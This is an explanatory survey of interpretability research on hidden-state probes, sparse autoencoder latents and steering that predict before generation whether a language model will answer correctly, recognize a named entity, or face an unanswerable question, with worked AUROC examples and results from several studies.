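# Hidden-state signals that predict a language model's errors before it answers

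## Hidden states, probes and how predictions are scored

A large language model answers a question by continuing its text. It converts the question into numbers, puts them through many arithmetic steps, and ends with a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. When the model lacks the fact it needs, it often produces a fluent, specific and wrong answer. Most researchers call this hallucination, though the narrower word confabulation fits better. Anyone with access to a model's weights can record the intermediate numbers. After the model has processed a question, but before it has produced a word in reply, these numbers differ on average between the questions it will get right and those it will get wrong.

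This kind of information is a pre-answer signal. A system can use it to decide when to look up the answer, pass the question to a stronger model or decline to answer. It also bears on the harder question of whether anything inside a model tracks the limits of the model's knowledge.

### One question on its way through a transformer

Given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", a language model should continue with "Apple". The model first splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each token with a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. This design is called the transformer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the version discussed here as the standard one behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models.

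No layer replaces the vector it receives. Each one computes two contributions and adds them on:

x(i, l) = x(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here x(i, l) is the vector for token i after layer l, a is the contribution from attention, and m is the contribution from a feedforward block, also called an MLP. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out the full arithmetic in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

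Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. For each token, an attention head assigns weights only to that token and earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of their vectors to the current position. The feedforward block works on one position at a time, and much factual recall seems to happen there. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives an idealized example with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", the feedforward block merges the two into a single feature, and that feature triggers associations stored in the weights, including basketball. Nothing in this mechanism guarantees that the associations are true.

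In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how two older open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete prompts like the one about Beats Music. For each model, they took about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, blocked attention between chosen positions in a band of neighboring layers, and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words ("is owned by") lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the drop occurring at earlier layers. Further tests showed that early feedforward blocks add associated facts to the representation of the subject's last token, information about the relation moves to the last position, and attention heads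 in the upper layers then extract the matching attribute from the subject. Geva and colleagues saw this extraction in about 70% of predictions. Because they sampled only correct completions, their results don't show what those same layers do when the fact is missing.

The last prompt token, here "by", matters more than any other position for what follows, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last can draw on the whole prompt. In a chat system, this token is usually part of a marker that opens the model's turn. After the final layer, a matrix converts the hidden state at this position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token as the first token of the answer, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which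 a temperature setting can sharpen or flatten. The new token is added to the text and the process repeats.

The model computes the hidden states of the last prompt token before it generates any of the answer, although the topmost state already determines the probabilities for the first token. These states also carry information about much more than that token. In *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026), a small network used only this token's hidden state from the middle layers of Qwen3.5-9B to predict the average hidden state over the entire answer, and it accounted for about 76% of the variance on validation prompts. Much of that variance presumably reflects topic and format, which are weak evidence of whether the answer will be right.

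### Training a probe and scoring it

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input while the model itself stays unchanged. The usual form is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 by the logistic function:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one learned weight for each entry of h, and b is a learned constant. Because the sum is linear, w defines a direction in the space of hidden states, and a question's score depends on how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

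The labels come from running the model. In *No Answer Needed*, for example, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) feed a question to the model, save the hidden state at the question's final token, and let the model answer at temperature zero. They then compare the answer with a reference and record 1 for correct or 0 for wrong. After thousands of questions, they average the hidden states in each group and use the difference between the two averages as w. Fitting w takes under three minutes on an ordinary processor; nearly all the computing goes into collecting the hidden states. The labels are specific to one model, since a small model may get a question wrong that a large one gets right. They also include the grader's mistakes, and the grader in this literature is usually an automatic text match.

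Most studies report the probe's success as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name is forbidding, but the quantity is easy to work out by hand. Suppose a probe has scored six questions:

| Question | Probe score | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | right |
| B | 0.74 | right |
| C | 0.68 | wrong |
| D | 0.55 | right |
| E | 0.40 | wrong |
| F | 0.22 | wrong |

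AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Here, the three right answers (A, B and D) and the three wrong ones (C, E and F) make nine pairs. A and B score higher than all three wrong answers, while D scores higher than E and F but lower than C. The right answer scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

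Halving every score in the table doesn't change the AUROC, so a high AUROC shows that a probe ranks questions well, but not that its predicted probabilities match the actual rates of success (calibration). An uneven mix of labels doesn't inflate the AUROC either. If a model gets 90% of its questions right, a "probe" that always predicts success has 90% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5.

A probe also needs a layer and a token position, and the way these are chosen can accidentally inflate its reported score. Each candidate layer's score contains some noise, so a researcher who tries thirty layers on the test questions and reports the best has picked partly for luck, and the published figure will be too high. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, avoids this problem on 444 programming tasks, using a small Qwen3 model whose hidden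 states have 2,560 entries. In each of 50 rounds, he set aside a random fifth of the tasks, chose the layer and the probe's settings by cross-validation on the rest, and only then scored the probe on the tasks he had set aside. The mean AUROC was 0.881, against 0.657 for a predictor that used only the length of the prompt. Of the eight candidate layers, layer 30 was chosen in 16 rounds, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. The layers differed by about half a point of AUROC in cross-validation, so the choice hardly mattered here. It can matter a lot with fewer examples, or with more layers and positions to choose from.

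Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues reserved 10,000 trivia questions for choosing the layer and used them for nothing else. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) is stricter when a probe is applied to a new kind of data. It keeps the layer chosen on the original data, so no example from the new set influences the choice.

The best layer to probe is usually past the middle. For predictions made before the answer, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, found median best layers of 19 out of 28, 25 out of 36 and 53 out of 64 in three sizes of Qwen3, though the best layer varied between datasets. Token position has a sharper effect. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) found that, on one reading-comprehension dataset, predictions from tokens in the first quarter of the question were close to chance and improved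 suddenly near its end, as one would expect if the prediction depends on the complete question.

### Sparse autoencoders and steering

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions in hidden states without using labels. Models seem to represent more properties than a hidden state has entries, so many properties overlap in the same numbers, and SAEs are meant to separate them. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Its first half computes a non-negative number for each direction, and its second half multiplies each direction by its number and adds the results. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the sum of the numbers, which pushes most of them to zero. Each direction, with its number, is called an SAE latent. Researchers examine which texts make a latent active and then give it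 a name such as "known entity". The name is their interpretation of those examples. Ferrando and colleagues cite an estimate that the reconstruction misses between 1 and 15% of the variance.

Steering means changing a hidden state during a run and observing what the model does. In the simplest version, the researcher takes a direction u from a probe or an SAE and replaces h with h + αu at some layer, where α sets the strength. In an example from the primer by Ferrando and colleagues, subtracting multiples of a sentiment direction makes a model write text of the opposite sentiment. Steering supplements probes, which only establish a correlation. A hidden state can contain information that no later layer uses, so finding out whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

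### Five things a probe can predict

Papers in this area describe their results in similar language ("the model knows what it knows") but train probes on quite different labels, five of which are common.

The test set of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues includes the question "What year was Thabo Mbeki born?" One probe might predict whether the model is familiar with Mbeki, whatever the question asks about him. Another might predict whether the question is answerable. This question is answerable, but "What did Thabo Mbeki dream about on his tenth birthday?" probably is not, however familiar his name is.

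A model may have many associations with Mbeki and still give the wrong year, so a probe that predicts whether the coming answer will be correct needs labels from actual answers. It works from the prompt alone. Judging an answer already given is easier, because the answer is in the text and its hidden states reflect its particular words. Mrykhin and Malykh distinguish the two tasks by where they take the hidden state, either just before the answer or near its end.

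The last target is abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge. Abstention is a behavior that varies with the model's caution, so a model may decline questions it would have got right or answer every question it is given. Ashok and May trained probes to predict abstention on two sets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions, and counted a probe's prediction only when its confidence passed a threshold. The probes made predictions for over 15% of one set and 44% of the other, and these matched the model's later behavior about 90% of the time. The probes did better at predicting refusals of malicious requests, with predictions for 83% of cases, but those refusals are a different behavior with different causes. The same method failed to predict which multiple-choice questions the model would get wrong.

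Despite that failure, probes can predict correctness in some settings. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got usable predictions from open-ended factual questions. They avoided multiple choice because a lucky guess gets the same label as real knowledge. Still, the failure shows that a good probe for one of the five targets is weak evidence about the other four.

### Error risk

"Will the answer be correct?" has a further ambiguity. A model defines a probability distribution over answers, and the same question can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, therefore propose to predict the error risk, which is the expected error over the model's own answer distribution:

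risk(x) = Σ p(a | x) · wrong(a)

The sum runs over all possible answers a to the prompt x, p(a | x) is the probability that the model produces a, and wrong(a) is 1 for an incorrect answer and 0 for a correct one. Most earlier pre-answer probes learned from the grade of a single greedy answer instead.

The greedy answer's grade and the error risk can differ widely. If a model gives Mbeki's birth year as 1942, which is right, with probability 0.4 and spreads the other 0.6 over a dozen wrong years, greedy decoding produces 1942 and is graded correct, but the error risk is 0.6. The greedy answer can also be wrong when the error risk is low, because the right answer's probability is split among several wordings and a wrong answer is the most probable single string. At temperature zero the model always gives its greedy answer, so the error risk is 0 if that answer is right and 1 if it is wrong.

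Miftakhova and Zaytsev estimate the risk by sampling ten answers at temperature 1 and taking the fraction that are wrong. They prove that no unbiased estimate from the same ten samples has lower variance. The estimate is still noisy, with a standard error of about 0.15 when the true risk is 0.6. But on SQuAD, a set of short-answer questions, training their probe on these fractions rather than on the grade of a single greedy answer raised its AUROC for all five models, from 0.73 to 0.78 in the best case and by 0.005 in the worst. On HotpotQA, where a question requires combining several facts, two of the five models showed no gain.

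### From finished statements to unwritten answers

Much of this work builds on *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), which studied sentences that were already complete. Azaria and Mitchell argued that tracking whether a sentence is true would help a model predict what comes next. For example, a remark about old misconceptions is more likely after "The sun orbits the Earth" than after a true sentence. They ran 6,084 true and false statements on six topics through two models, then trained a small neural network to classify the statements from the hidden states at the end of each one. To stop the classifier from learning the subject matter, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

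It labeled 71% of statements correctly for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, where guessing gives 50%. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave 54%. The 71% and 83% figures come from whichever of five layers scored best on the test topics, so they have the selection bias described above. The other layers scored 64 to 69% for OPT-6.7b and 71 to 81% for Llama 2 7B.

Azaria and Mitchell then had OPT write 245 factual sentences, which human judges checked. The classifier's accuracy fell to 64% at its best layer, where the AUROC was 0.76. It ranked the sentences fairly well but labeled far too many of them true. They raised the cutoff from 0.5 to about 0.88, a value they set on a separate portion of the sentences, and accuracy rose to 71%.

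The paper's title overstates this evidence, since a false sentence need not be a lie. The paper also explains why detecting a false statement after it is written differs from predicting one. A model commits to one token at a time. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", a phrase made plausible by Pluto's former status as the smallest planet, few true endings remain. The hidden state may come to reflect the error only after the model has written it.

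Predicting the error from the question alone was a separate problem, and some work on it came earlier. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues name a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues as a forerunner that used a similar probe, but on proprietary models and without public code. Miftakhova and Zaytsev consider the same study only a precursor because its self-evaluations start from a proposed answer. The study appears to have included both kinds of test, one using the question alone and one using a proposed answer. In 2024, Gottesman and Geva predicted a model's accuracy on questions about an entity from the hidden states of the entity's name, and Ji and colleagues trained probes on the query alone. Later work covered trivia, arithmetic and programming tasks.

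Predicting errors before the answer is generally slightly less accurate than predicting them after it. In Miftakhova and Zaytsev's comparison, the best probe after the answer beat the best probe before it by about 4% on SQuAD and 7% on HotpotQA, averaged over five models. For Qwen3.5-9B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the probe before the answer did better, scoring 0.82 compared with 0.77 after it.

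## Recognizing an entity

Most factual questions name an entity, such as a person or place. The hidden state at the last token of the name carries information about whether the model can recall facts about that entity, a signal called entity recognition. Researchers read the signal at this token because it is the first position with access to the whole name, and because Geva and colleagues found that the early layers gather facts associated with the entity there.

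A model can copy a name without recognizing it. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether a model could write out a full name from the hidden state of its last token when prompted by a single learned vector. The state at the middle layers was enough for names that were frequent in the training data, but not for less common ones. The model still copied the less common names almost perfectly when it could see the text they came from. It can therefore repeat an unfamiliar name correctly throughout a made-up answer.

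A model can also recognize an entity without knowing the fact the question asks for. Any large model stores many facts about Napoleon, but it may lack the name of his military academy. Even when the fact is stored, the later layers may fail to extract it. A model can also answer correctly without recognizing the entity, for example by guessing that a film it has never encountered is a drama.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) counts a model as recognizing an entity only if its answer states a specific fact that is true of that exact entity, not a namesake, and that nobody could guess or take from the prompt. A second language model judges the answers and gives no credit for plausible details it can't verify. Most labels used in work on hidden states are less strict.

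### The known-entity and unknown-entity latents

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search two sizes of Gemma 2, Google's family of open models, for a recognition signal. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 movies, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, and had the model complete statements such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They classified an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

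This rule is uneven because the dataset has three kinds of attribute for players and six for movies. The model may therefore be wrong about most attributes of a "known" movie. Some attributes, such as a song's genre, are also easy to guess. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that guessing causes labeling errors and say they wanted a reasonable division rather than a perfect one. Dropping the borderline entities also makes the two groups easier to tell apart than they would be in a random sample.

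They then recorded which SAE latents were active at the last token of each name, at every layer. The separation score of latent j for known entities is a difference between two firing rates:

s_known(j) = f_known(j) − f_unknown(j)

Here f_known(j) is the fraction of known entities on which latent j is above zero, and f_unknown(j) is the same fraction for unknown entities. A latent that is above zero on 70% of known movies and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 on movies. Reversing the sign gives the score for unknown entities.

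A latent could score well on basketball players and be useless for everything else. To find a general one, Ferrando and colleagues computed each score separately for the four entity types and chose the latent with the best worst case:

known-entity latent = argmax over j of [ min over t of s_known(j, t) ]

Here t runs over the four types and j over the latents of all layers. A latent scoring 0.5 on every type would rank above one scoring 0.9 on three types and 0.1 on the fourth. They excluded latents active on more than 2% of random tokens from a general text collection. They found the unknown-entity latent by the same procedure.

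The best separation scores in Gemma 2 2B rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 of 26, and then level off. Worst-case scores across the four entity types also rise toward the middle of the network, so latents that work for all four are concentrated there. The two latents selected for this model are at layers 13 and 15.

Some of the published examples deliberately pair a real name or title with a slightly altered one. The known-entity latent fires on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-entity latent fires on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". These examples are hand-picked, but they show that a familiar first name or a phrase that resembles a film title isn't enough to activate the known-entity latent.

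Ferrando and colleagues ran a larger test on both Gemma models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff. They had already repeated the search on Llama and again found the best latents in the middle layers.

| Share of new songs that activate | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the unknown-entity latent | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| the known-entity latent | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

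The difference is in the expected direction in all three models. But in both Gemma models, the unknown-entity latent failed to activate on nearly half of the songs, so its inactivity is poor evidence that a model has information about an entity. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data anyway, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, and new songs often reuse old titles.

Ferrando and colleagues concluded that the predictability of a token can't explain the latents. "Men" is easier to guess after "12 Angry" than after "20 Angry", so latents that tracked predictability could also respond differently to the two phrases. But when they compared the latents' activity with each token's probability across a large collection of web text, they found correlations of at most 0.067.

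That control is weaker than it looks, because the known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B fires on only 0.6% of tokens, and a signal that rare can't correlate strongly with something measured on every token. If the latent were simply on or off, and the tokens it fired on were a full standard deviation more predictable than the rest, the correlation would still be only about 0.08, not far above the measured 0.067. The control works better for the unknown-entity latent, whose correlation in the same model is zero, although the tokens it fires on are somewhat less predictable than average.

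Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, retested the two latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, on 800 entities from the original test set. The known-entity latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity latent did so with an AUROC of 0.745. Both latents carry a real signal, but either one alone is a mediocre detector.

Detectors that aren't limited to one of these latents do better. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) kept the wording of questions about capitals, official languages and currencies fixed and varied only the entity. A detector built on SAE features of the same chat model identified unknown entities with AUROCs of 0.978, 0.931 and 1.000, while uncertainty in the model's output did little better than chance at best. The detector still reached 0.96 on 30 groups of capital questions chosen so that a measure of the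 entity's prominence didn't help. The samples are small (28 to 59 groups), but the result suggests that the signal doesn't only track fame. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) also found that obscure real entities could be separated from common ones in this model, and invented entities from real ones.

In their conference abstract, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) write that the result "shows that models can have self-knowledge", but in another version they write only that it "suggests" they might. The weaker wording fits the evidence better. Steering with the latents changes whether a chat model declines to answer and how much later heads attend to the name. This is evidence that the latents influence the model's behavior, but it doesn't make the known and unknown labels more exact.

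### KEEN: from recognition to expected accuracy

Known and unknown are coarse categories, since a model may have two facts about one entity and two hundred about another. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) instead trained a probe called KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of Entities) to predict the share of questions about an entity that the model will answer correctly.

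KEEN never sees a question. The model reads "This document describes" followed by the entity's name, and Gottesman and Geva take the hidden state at the last token of the name from three neighboring layers, about three-quarters of the way through the network. They rescale every entry to lie between 0 and 1 and average the three vectors into one vector z. The probe takes the usual logistic form, σ(θ · z), where θ holds the learned weights, and training minimizes the squared error

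(y − σ(θ · z))²

where y is the model's actual accuracy on questions about that entity. They built the questions from Wikidata for 3,472 entities, at an average of 5.3 questions each, and tested the probe on entities it had not seen in training.

Across six models, from GPT-2 XL to the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, KEEN's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, which corresponds to between a third and a half of the variance between entities. The number of views of an entity's Wikipedia page correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32. Gottesman and Geva also trained KEEN to predict the share of correct claims in biographies written by two of the models, with correlations of 0.66 for Vicuna 13B and up to 0.77 for Pythia 12B. A probe trained on the short questions also predicted accuracy in the biographies, with correlations of about 0.6.

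Raw page views are a crude measure of fame, though. When Gottesman and Geva used a thresholded logarithm of the views instead, popularity alone reached 0.65 on Vicuna's biographies, about the same as KEEN. The KEEN probe did better in every other comparison.

A variant of KEEN gives some idea of what the probe detects. It converts the hidden states into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary, so each learned weight corresponds to a readable token. Tokens such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" raise the predicted accuracy, and many of those that lower it are numbers, abbreviations or word endings. Gottesman and Geva interpret the first group as clusters of knowledge and the second as holes in it. KEEN probably also gets some of its accuracy by identifying an entity's type. If a model is generally accurate about football clubs, a probe that detects football clubs will make decent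 predictions without measuring what the model has stored about any one club.

For Pythia 12B and Vicuna 13B, KEEN scores were also lower for entities where the model hedged on a larger share of the questions, with replies such as "I don't know". This correlation is consistent with the idea that hedging uses similar information, but doesn't establish it.

Gottesman and Geva separately fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for each of 20 entities, using paragraphs from the entity's Wikipedia article. They then scored the entities with the original probe, trained before the fine-tuning. On average, accuracy on these entities rose by 0.16 and the KEEN score by 0.18, so the probe's scores reflected the newly learned facts without retraining.

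For other entities, accuracy fell after the fine-tuning while the KEEN scores barely changed. Gottesman and Geva examined 85 such cases, in which accuracy had dropped from 0.50 to 0.24 on average and the score had gone from 0.46 to 0.49. They copied the hidden states of the entity's name from a middle layer into the second-to-last layer of the same fine-tuned model, bypassing most of the layers in between. This restored accuracy to within 0.01 of its original level on average. The facts were still in the representation of the name, but the later layers had stopped producing them. KEEN measures something closer to what the representation contains than to what the model will output, and the two can differ greatly.

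### Familiar names, wrong answers

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tests whether familiarity and factual knowledge grow together as models get larger, as they should if they were the same thing. It covers four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models. Brzezinka put 42 famous, 42 obscure but real and 42 invented names from each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians) into short questions such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence." He took his main measurements at the last prompt token rather than at the name, where an odd string of letters has its most direct effect.

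He also sampled five answers for each famous athlete and had another language model grade them. The last two columns show the number of athletes whose five answers all passed.

| Bielik model | Probe AUROC, famous vs. invented | All five correct, strict grading | All five correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
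| 11B | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The strict grading also penalized some answers that hit the length limit, so the lenient column is fairer. Even with lenient grading, the smallest model consistently gave correct answers about only 6 of the 42 athletes, although its hidden states separated famous from invented names almost perfectly. Small models often identified the person correctly but added false achievements, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won.

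Probes trained on one category also worked on the others, with an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, which agrees with the type-independent latents in Gemma. Brzezinka also measured, without any training, how concentrated a feedforward block's activity is on a few of its neurons. The better of two such measures separated famous from invented athletes with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.98.

Separating correct from incorrect answers within the famous group was much harder. The probe reached 0.93 for the largest model under lenient grading, but in several other comparisons it did no better than a probe trained on shuffled labels. Because there were only 42 names, these failures are weak evidence that the information is missing.

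Famous names are easy to tell from invented ones, and because the scores are already near-perfect in the smallest model, they can't show whether recognition improves with size. Brzezinka also labeled the athletes "known" because they are famous, without checking what each model could recall. The 1.5B model might well fail the two-attribute rule on some of them. His probe probably comes closest to detecting how often a name appeared in training.

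### Obscure facts, rare aliases and lookalike names

Gottesman and Geva give the clearest example of an obscure fact about a famous person. KEEN can predict that a model will be 55% truthful about Napoleon, but not whether it will correctly name the military academy he attended. KEEN's input contains only his name, so it assigns the same score to every question about him. The Gemma latents have a similar limitation in prompts like "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". The title comes before the words about directing, and attention covers only earlier tokens, so the state at the end of the title is the same whatever attribute comes next. If the words about directing come first, as in "Who directed 12 Angry Men?", the state could reflect them, but the label would still describe the movie as a whole. Predicting whether a model will get an obscure fact about a famous entity right requires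 a separate label for each answer.

The known-entity signal depends on which name the prompt uses, even when the model can recall relevant facts when given another name. Che and Li asked Gemma 2 2B the same questions under a common and a rare name, for example "What genre is Battlefield Play4Free?" and "What genre is BFP4F?" Across 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and also raised the activity of the known-entity latent.

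The original known and unknown labels can't show this because they are based on prompts that use one name per entity. For KEEN's target, Gottesman and Geva phrased each question in several ways, including with aliases of the entity, and gave credit if any version produced a right answer. This is a sensible measure of what a model knows about the entity, but it may overestimate how well the model will answer a user who only types "BFP4F".

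An invented name that resembles a real one can trigger an "unknown" signal just because it is an odd string. Brzezinka compared famous athletes, obscure athletes and invented names. His probe separated famous from obscure athletes with an AUROC of at least 0.998, which invented spellings can't explain because all of those names were real. It also separated obscure real names from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91, even though the models should know almost nothing about either group. The probe therefore also detects something about the invented strings, although part of that difference may come from slight familiarity with the real names.

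Most people would read "Michael Joordan", one of Ferrando and colleagues' examples, as a typo. The unknown-entity latent fires on the name, but the example doesn't establish whether the model could still recall Michael Jordan's team and birthplace from the misspelling. Prompting the model for those facts would settle that. No such test is possible for Wilson Brown, an invented player who is another of their examples, because any birthplace the model gives is wrong. The rule for unknown entities would therefore group him with a real player the model has never encountered, although only the real player's birthplace could be looked up.

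## Recognizing a question that has no answer

The question of where Wilson Brown, the invented player, was born has no answer, but the same question about an obscure real player does. Answerability depends only on the question and any text supplied with it, so it is the same for every model.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, list six overlapping situations in which a model should withhold a definite answer. Three of them matter most for work on hidden states:

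- Missing context: a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.
- False premise: "In what year did Robert Lewandowski win the World Cup?" assumes that he won it.
- Unknowable fact: no record exists of what Thabo Mbeki dreamed about on his tenth birthday.

The question of what Napoleon's military academy was called has a documented answer, so it belongs in none of these groups. A model that gets it wrong lacks that fact.

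Many experiments supply a passage and count a question as unanswerable if the passage doesn't contain the answer. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) gives the example of a question about when the NBA added the three-point line, paired with a passage about a soccer league. This question counts as unanswerable even though a model may well have learned the year in training. A probe trained on such labels learns to detect whether the passage answers the question, so its output is weak evidence about which facts are stored in the model's weights.

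### Questions that the passage doesn't answer

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that invents an answer to a question still represents the fact that the passage doesn't contain one. They studied three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters on three datasets. SQuAD 2.0 already includes plausible questions that its passages don't answer. For Natural Questions, they paired each query with a wrong paragraph from the right article, choosing the one closest in meaning to the query. For MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, they replaced one or more of the necessary paragraphs with similar ones.

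They scored detection with F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged questions that really are unanswerable) and recall R (the share of unanswerable questions that get flagged):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

When scoring the model's own replies, the researchers counted any attempt at an answer as a judgment that the question was answerable, even if the answer was wrong. The table gives the results for Flan-UL2, which has 20 billion parameters, multiplied by 100. The last row is calculated from the share of unanswerable questions in each test set.

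| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's replies, ordinary prompt | 46.3 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
| Model's replies, prompt with a hint | 92.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 |
| Probe, ordinary prompt | 90.4 | 87.3 | 78.3 |
| Calling every question unanswerable | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

The hint was an instruction about what to reply if the question had no answer. It greatly changed the models' behavior, but it also lowered the quality of answers to answerable questions by an average of 8.3% across the three models.

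Slobodkin and colleagues also looked at the model's lower-ranked answers. Beam search keeps several candidate answers and outputs the most probable one. As they increased the number of candidates, more of the unanswerable questions had at least one candidate that identified the question as unanswerable, even though the model's top answer hardly changed.

The probe was a logistic regression trained on 800 questions, using the final-layer hidden state of the first generated token, at the boundary between reading the question and answering it. It did far better than the model's ordinary replies. Its score on Natural Questions is less impressive than it looks, because 69% of the test questions there are unanswerable, so labeling every question unanswerable would already score fairly well. On the other two datasets, the probe beats that trivial strategy by more than 20 points.

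Slobodkin and colleagues compared the probe with one trained on the model's first layer, which scored between 15 and 48. That layer represents a single token without its context, so the main probe could still be relying on the question's wording. Better evidence came from training the probe on one dataset and testing it on another. Its scores dropped but stayed well above those of the first-layer probe.

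Finally, to test whether the model uses this information, they computed the smallest change to the hidden states that prevents any linear classifier from separating answerable from unanswerable questions. They applied it to Flan-UL2 on SQuAD as the model began its answer. With beam search, the F1 of the model's replies fell from 50.1 to 31.2. When an acknowledgment that the question had no answer counted in any beam candidate, F1 fell from 65.4 to 32.7. Exact-match accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the change affected more than the model's recognition of unanswerable questions.

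The experiment is evidence that the erased information affects behavior, but it covers only one model and one dataset. It also erases the information at the final layer, whose state the model converts directly into word scores. The erasure may have removed an "unanswerable" reply that earlier layers had already computed, rather than the information that led to that reply.

### Transfer to other datasets and other kinds of question

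*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) fills the main gap in the 2023 evidence. It repeated the transfer test on six newer models, this time at the last prompt token. Probes trained on SQuAD 2.0 and tested on MuSiQue, or the reverse, had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.90. In the paper's version of MuSiQue, each question appears twice, once with the paragraph it needs and once with a similar paragraph in its place. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.48 on this version, so wording can't explain the probes' success.

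A probe can rank the questions in a new dataset well and still put the cutoff in the wrong place. Lavi and colleagues retested the kind of classifier that Slobodkin and colleagues used, on two newer models and four datasets. The classifier found about 87% of the unanswerable questions when the training and test data came from the same dataset, but its recall dropped by an average of 30% on other datasets. Kamiński and colleagues had similar trouble when they used a probe to decide when a model should abstain. In the two models they examined most closely, a cutoff learned from other kinds of questions flagged 94 to 99% of the math problems and none of the SQuAD questions.

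Lavi and colleagues found a single direction that transferred better to other datasets. They subtracted the average hidden state of answerable questions from that of unanswerable ones at each layer and at several positions after the question. They added each resulting direction to the hidden states and kept the one that most increased the probability of the first piece of the word "unanswerable". The direction's recall was a little lower on the original dataset, at 82 to 84%, but fell by only 7.4% on others. When they checked 100 misclassified examples by hand, they judged that 26 had the wrong label.

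One signal may not cover all kinds of unanswerable question. In Kamiński and colleagues' experiments, probes transferred well between two sets of math problems with missing information (0.77 to 0.97). But probes trained on SelfAware scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of those math sets. SelfAware mixes ordinary trivia with questions nobody can settle, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics.

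This might mean that models represent unknowable facts separately, but Kamiński and colleagues left that question open. SelfAware has a serious flaw, which is that its answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and look different. Counting words was enough to separate them with an AUROC of 0.94 in Kamiński and colleagues' test and 0.87 in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the hidden states predictable from the words, transfer to the same math set rose above 0.65 in three of the six models.

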